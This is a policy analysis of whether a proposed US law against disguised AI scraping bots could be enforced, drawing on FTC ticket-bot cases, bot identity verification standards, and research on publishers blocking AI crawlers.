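The identity of the first defendant could matter as much as any precedent, because a judge can rule a law unconstitutional as applied to one person and leave it in force for everyone else. An AI company that had disguised its crawler to collect millions of articles would have a poor chance of persuading a court that its case was like Corliss Lamont's. A newspaper that had spent a month checking Amazon's prices would have a much better chance, so the FTC has good reason to start with the AI company.

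## Whether the law could be enforced

Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance told AdExchanger that she hoped steep penalties, combined with monitoring by websites and enforcers, would help deter malicious scraping. Congress tried a similar approach in 2016 with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act against brokers who buy up event tickets. The FTC and the states enforce that law too, and the brokers use some of the same tricks as disguised scrapers, including proxies that hide where a request comes from.

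### The record of the 2016 ticket-bot law

The BOTS Act makes it illegal to circumvent a "security measure, access control system, or other technological control" that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or keep its online queue in order. Brokers also may not resell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the evasion or should have known about it. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against the broker Elite Events, violating the BOTS Act counts as breaking an FTC rule. The agency can therefore seek penalties for a first offense, as it could under the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act.

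The FTC has brought five known actions under the law.

| Filed | Defendant | Allegation | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Three New York brokers | Bought more than 150,000 tickets with bots, hidden IP addresses and false accounts | $31 million in penalties, of which they had to pay $3.7 million |
| 18 August 2025 | Key Investment Group, Maryland | Bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year through thousands of accounts | Judge refused to dismiss the case in April 2026 |
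| 18 September 2025 | Live Nation and Ticketmaster | Let brokers exceed ticket limits and profited from the resales | Judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026 |
| 27 July 2026 | Elite Events, Georgia | Exceeded the limit at more than 2,400 events | $10.7 million in penalties, of which it has to pay $300,000 |
| 15 October 2026 | REPS & Company, California | Bought more than 18.5 million tickets and made at least $120.8 million | Pending |

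The 2021 action was still the only one when President Trump ordered the FTC in March 2025 to enforce the law rigorously, according to Axios' *Lawmakers hope to crack down on ticket-buying bots*. A year later, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau named ticketing as a priority, National Law Review's *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026* (2026) reported. Four of the five actions thus came after that order. Publishers may not get the same presidential support, because very few people have noticed a disguised crawler, compared with the millions who have failed to get a Taylor Swift ticket.

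Penalties in the two settled actions came to about $42 million, but the defendants had to pay only about $4 million because they couldn't afford the rest. Elite Events paid $300,000, less than a tenth of the more than $3.5 million in profit it allegedly made from events where it broke the limit. The FTC can collect the full amount if Elite's owners lied about their finances, and the settlement permanently bars them from the tactics in the complaint.

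The 2021 penalties don't seem to have frightened other brokers much. The FTC alleges that Elite and REPS were both breaking the law from 2022 onward. It also says that Elite's owners appeared in a CBS documentary in April 2025, a month after Trump's order, and boasted about their circumvention software. (Elite neither admitted nor denied the allegations, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026) notes.)

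The ticket cases are a fairly good guide to how small scraping vendors would react to the bill, because those vendors are similar to Elite. OpenAI's reaction is hard to predict from these cases, because a large AI developer, unlike a ticket broker, can pay a $10 million penalty and has a reputation to lose.

The FTC can also move faster than it did on tickets. It has completed 14 enforcement actions under its 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, and won consumers more than $80 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). But the victims in those cases were people who lost money to scammers, while a disguised crawler usually harms a company. Any penalty also goes to the Treasury.

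Luján has already seen one bot law, the 2016 BOTS Act, go unused. He and Marsha Blackburn, who had worked on that act, proposed to strengthen it through the MAIN Event Ticketing Act. Blackburn said Congress had given the FTC the tools and now had to make sure the agency used them, according to the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Blackburn Introduce Update To BOTS Act To Help FTC Combat Bots*. The bill would require ticket sellers to report successful bot attacks to the FTC, which would run a complaint database, share the complaints with state attorneys general, and report to Congress on its enforcement.

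The House version of the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act contains none of these measures. The reporting duty would matter less for publishers, who are eager to complain, than it does for ticket sellers. The FTC accuses Ticketmaster of tolerating brokers because it earns fees on their resales, and of rejecting an identity check in 2021 because it was "too effective". A public count of complaints and cases would be more useful, since it would at least show Congress whether the FTC was using the new law.

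Enforcement can take years even when the agency is willing. The FTC began investigating Key Investment Group in December 2023, according to Moderelli (2025), in *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations*, and sued 20 months later. The company replied that it used no bots, and the judge rejected that argument eight months after the FTC sued, as Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*. The company had also sued the FTC, and the judge let that constitutional challenge proceed the same week (Koenig (2026), in *FTC Must Face Ticketers' Challenge To Its BOTS Act Case*). A well-funded AI company could likewise contest an enforcement suit and sue the agency.

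The FTC's case against Ticketmaster has reached the stage where the company must hand over internal documents (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Fourteen months after suing, the FTC was still arguing that Ticketmaster couldn't blame unnamed scalpers (Bolado, 2026, *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers*). An AI company accused of disguised scraping would probably blame unnamed vendors likewise.

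### Finding out who runs the bot

The FTC has to name a defendant, which is difficult when the offense consists largely of hiding who the defendant is. Someone who copies a free article leaves only a line in the server's log. Ticket brokers were easier to identify because a broker needs an account, an email address and a credit card to buy a ticket, and then has to offer it for sale. Ticketmaster had flagged Key Investment Group's use of thousands of accounts as early as 2018, PYMNTS reports.

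Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace* describes an example of such a log from the Financial Times, in which one account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from roughly 700,000 IP addresses. That is fewer than two articles per address, so no single address would have looked unusual. The newspaper could connect the requests because they all used the same subscriber account, which presumably had payment details too, but a site without logins would have had no way to connect them.

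One way the FTC could get around this is to plant test pages. It could hire the university researchers who showed each visitor different details and then checked which ones a chatbot repeated, or it could copy their method. If the chatbot repeated a detail shown only to a visitor that identified itself as Chrome on a home connection in Ohio, the text almost certainly reached the chatbot through that visit.

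The test shows who ended up with the page but not who sent the bot, because the AI company may have bought the text from a vendor, which may have bought it from someone else. The test also works much better for retrieval than for training, since a detail from one page may take a year to appear in a new model, or may never appear.

The House bill's first prohibition applies only if a bot burdens a site. A single request to a test site hardly does, so the FTC would have to find the same bot in a real publisher's logs. The second prohibition, on posing as a human for generative AI, requires intent rather than a burden, and a server log can't show what an engineer intended.

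Vendors' records could fill both gaps. A service that charges by the page has to know how many pages each customer ordered, and it may well keep the pages' URLs in case of a billing dispute. TollBit's list of nearly 40 scraping services, also cited in Digiday's *WTF is the IAB’s AI Accountability for Publishers Act*, would give the FTC far fewer suspects than a log with 700,000 addresses, and one vendor's customer list could lead the agency to dozens of AI companies.

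The buyers also have records. If an AI company paid for 10,000 pages from one newspaper in a week, and the newspaper's log shows about 10,000 unusual visits identified as Chrome, the two records support each other. Contracts and internal messages could then show whether the company knew how the vendor worked. The Elite complaint relies on this kind of evidence. It quotes an email telling more than 50 employees and agents to "buy all we can" for one concert, using a new account and card number if they had bought before, and it names the executive who negotiated with the proxy services.

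But the FTC gets such records only after it has picked someone to investigate, so the publishers or a whistleblower would have to give it a lead. The publishers would also have to keep their logs. The House bill gives the government six years to sue, but a busy site may delete detailed logs within weeks because they are expensive to store.

### Operators abroad

Many of Elite's ticket buyers worked abroad, and most of REPS's were in the Philippines, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits*. The FTC could still sue the American companies that employed them. It could likewise sue an American AI company that orders pages from a foreign scraping service, since the House bill also covers anyone who causes a stealth bot to be deployed.

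Suing the foreign service itself would be harder. The FTC Act covers deceptive practices abroad if they cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, and the House bill gives the FTC the same jurisdiction it has under that act. The act's provision on foreign conduct expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it. An American court might well agree to hear the case, as one did with Reddit's suit against the Lithuanian company Oxylabs. But courts in most countries won't collect a penalty for another country's government, so the FTC would need the service to have money or customers in the United States.

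Operators with neither would have little reason to care about the law. Some of the bots that Coffey traces to Russia and China may belong to operators in other countries, though, because an IP address shows only the location of the last machine that relayed the request. American and Russian companies can each route requests through the other's country.

Other countries could pass the same law for their own operators. In October, a coalition including The Times, the Financial Times and Condé Nast urged the British government to support a bill that Coffey says follows the American one. Tobitt thinks the bill is unlikely to pass without the government's backing.

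Robocalls suggest how well a law can be enforced when offenders are numerous, easy to replace and often abroad. The FTC (2026) told the Senate Commerce Committee that it had filed 175 enforcement actions over unwanted calls, against 575 companies and 449 individuals, and had collected nearly $400 million. It still received nearly 1.1 million reports of robocalls in fiscal 2025, though there might have been more without the lawsuits.

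### How an honest bot can prove its identity

If a website can reliably recognize the bots it wants, it can treat everything else with suspicion and doesn't need the FTC to keep bots out. So the other half of enforcement is a way to verify the identity of bots that don't disguise themselves.

The older method is to publish a list of the bot's IP addresses, as OpenAI does. This works well for a large company's crawlers, but a small operator who rents cloud servers may share an address with strangers or get a new one every day. The method doesn't work for an agent that runs in a user's own browser, because the agent has the user's address.

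Web Bot Auth, a proposal that came out of Cloudflare, uses cryptographic signatures instead. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group on it in 2025. It works like this:

1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file on its own website.
2. Before each request, the bot uses the private key to sign a short text. The text includes the name of the site it is about to visit and the time at which the signature expires.
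3. The bot sends the signature in the request's headers, along with the location of the public key.
4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have produced it.
5. The site decides whether it wants that operator's bot.

An impostor can copy GPTBot's user-agent string but can't forge OpenAI's signature. A dishonest site also can't reuse a signature it has received to visit another site, because the signature specifies the first site and soon expires. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

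A valid signature proves only that the sender controls a particular key. A scraper can quickly register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request. The site would learn that the bot belongs to "fast-reader.example", but not who owns that domain. Signatures therefore help a site admit operators it already trusts, but do little to help it assess operators it doesn't know.

The site also can't tell from the signature what the operator will do with the page. An operator could state its purpose in a signed header, which would make it hard to deny later that it made the statement, but wouldn't make the statement more likely to be true.

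The House bill does not mention or require address lists or signatures, and the FTC could not add them by regulation. A bot that truthfully calls itself GPTBot would meet the bill's identity requirement even if the site had no way to verify the name.

Congress went further on robocalls. Callers can fake their number much as bots fake a user-agent string, and a 2019 law led to rules that require phone companies to sign caller ID information cryptographically. The number of robocall reports in 2025 suggests that signing doesn't stop determined callers, but it helps investigators trace a call to the company that let it onto the network. The web has no equivalent of a phone company to vouch for each request, so bot operators have to sign their own requests.

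### Standards for saying what AI may do with a page

Another IETF group, AI Preferences, started in early 2025 to solve a related problem. Robots.txt lets a site say which bots may visit, but not what they may do with what they find. The group is working on a shared vocabulary for uses such as search and AI training, and on ways to attach a site's preferences to its pages. In the drafts, a site that welcomes crawlers but objects to training could write:

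```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The group meant to finish in August 2025, but its documents were still drafts at the start of 2026. Defining the uses is the difficult part. Google's search page, for example, now often begins with an AI-written answer, and publishers and search companies disagree about whether that is still "search".

Meanwhile, Cloudflare introduced its own version, Content Signals, in September 2025, with separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training. In December 2025, a group of publishers and technology companies released Really Simple Licensing, which also lets a site set a price for its content. A crawler may therefore have to read several formats to follow every site's preferences.

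These formats all carry a message from the site to the bot, while the bill calls for one from the bot to the site. Their vocabulary could still help, because a bot could state its purpose in the same words that sites use for their preferences. A site's software could then compare the two automatically.

The bill wouldn't require anyone to obey publishers' preferences about bots. In February 2026, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body for online advertising, proposed a stronger law that would let publishers sue bot operators in federal court for the value of the publishers' content. Publishers could get triple damages from operators that ignored robots.txt or misstated their identity. They wouldn't have to wait for the FTC to act, but they would still have to identify the operator.

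### Does blocking help publishers?

The News/Media Alliance says the bill would give publishers "the tools to block bad bots". Even if it did, publishers would have to decide whether to use them, and the best-known study on the subject is discouraging.

Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers and Ron Berman of the Wharton School released *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* at the end of 2025. They compared changes in traffic at large news publishers that had used robots.txt to bar AI bots with changes over the same period at publishers that hadn't. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all publishers equally, such as a change to Google's rankings. Blocking was followed by a 23% fall in total traffic relative to not blocking. Some of the lost traffic may have been the bots that publishers wanted to keep out, but visits by real consumers also fell by 14%.

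It is hard to see how blocking could drive away that many readers. According to TollBit, AI applications supply only about one in 800 of the visits publishers get from other sites and apps, so losing all of them would barely reduce a publisher's traffic. Blocking might also reduce direct visits, which don't count as referrals, if some people see a newspaper's name in a chatbot's answer and later go to its site. Or the publishers that blocked may have been the ones whose readers had already begun to leave for chatbots. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between publishers, but not for differences that appear around the time they decide to block. The true effect is probably smaller than 14%, though it could still be a real loss.

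The study also can't show what would happen under the bill. The publishers blocked bots only through robots.txt, so they may have disappeared from the answers of AI systems that obeyed it while disguised bots kept taking their articles for other systems. Many of their rivals didn't block bots, so AI systems could use the rivals' articles instead. If the law worked and most publishers blocked at once, chatbots would have less news to offer, and more people might go back to reading it at the source.

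Publishers also block bots so that they can sell access to their content. Jon Roberts, innovation chief of People Inc., which publishes People magazine, said at a Digiday event in October that the company now allows 38 bots and blocks tens of millions of AI crawler requests a day. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, said in 2025 that blocking had led AI companies to negotiate.

Whether that pays depends on the price of the license. Take a publisher with 10 million human visits a month that earns $20 in advertising per 1,000 visits. If blocking reduced those visits by 14%, it would lose $28,000 a month, or $336,000 a year. A license worth more than that would leave it better off, even before counting savings on servers. The largest publishers have signed deals for far more. Zhao and Berman's estimate is for large publishers, so a small paper can't assume it would lose the same share of its readers.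 A small paper is also much less likely to be offered a license.
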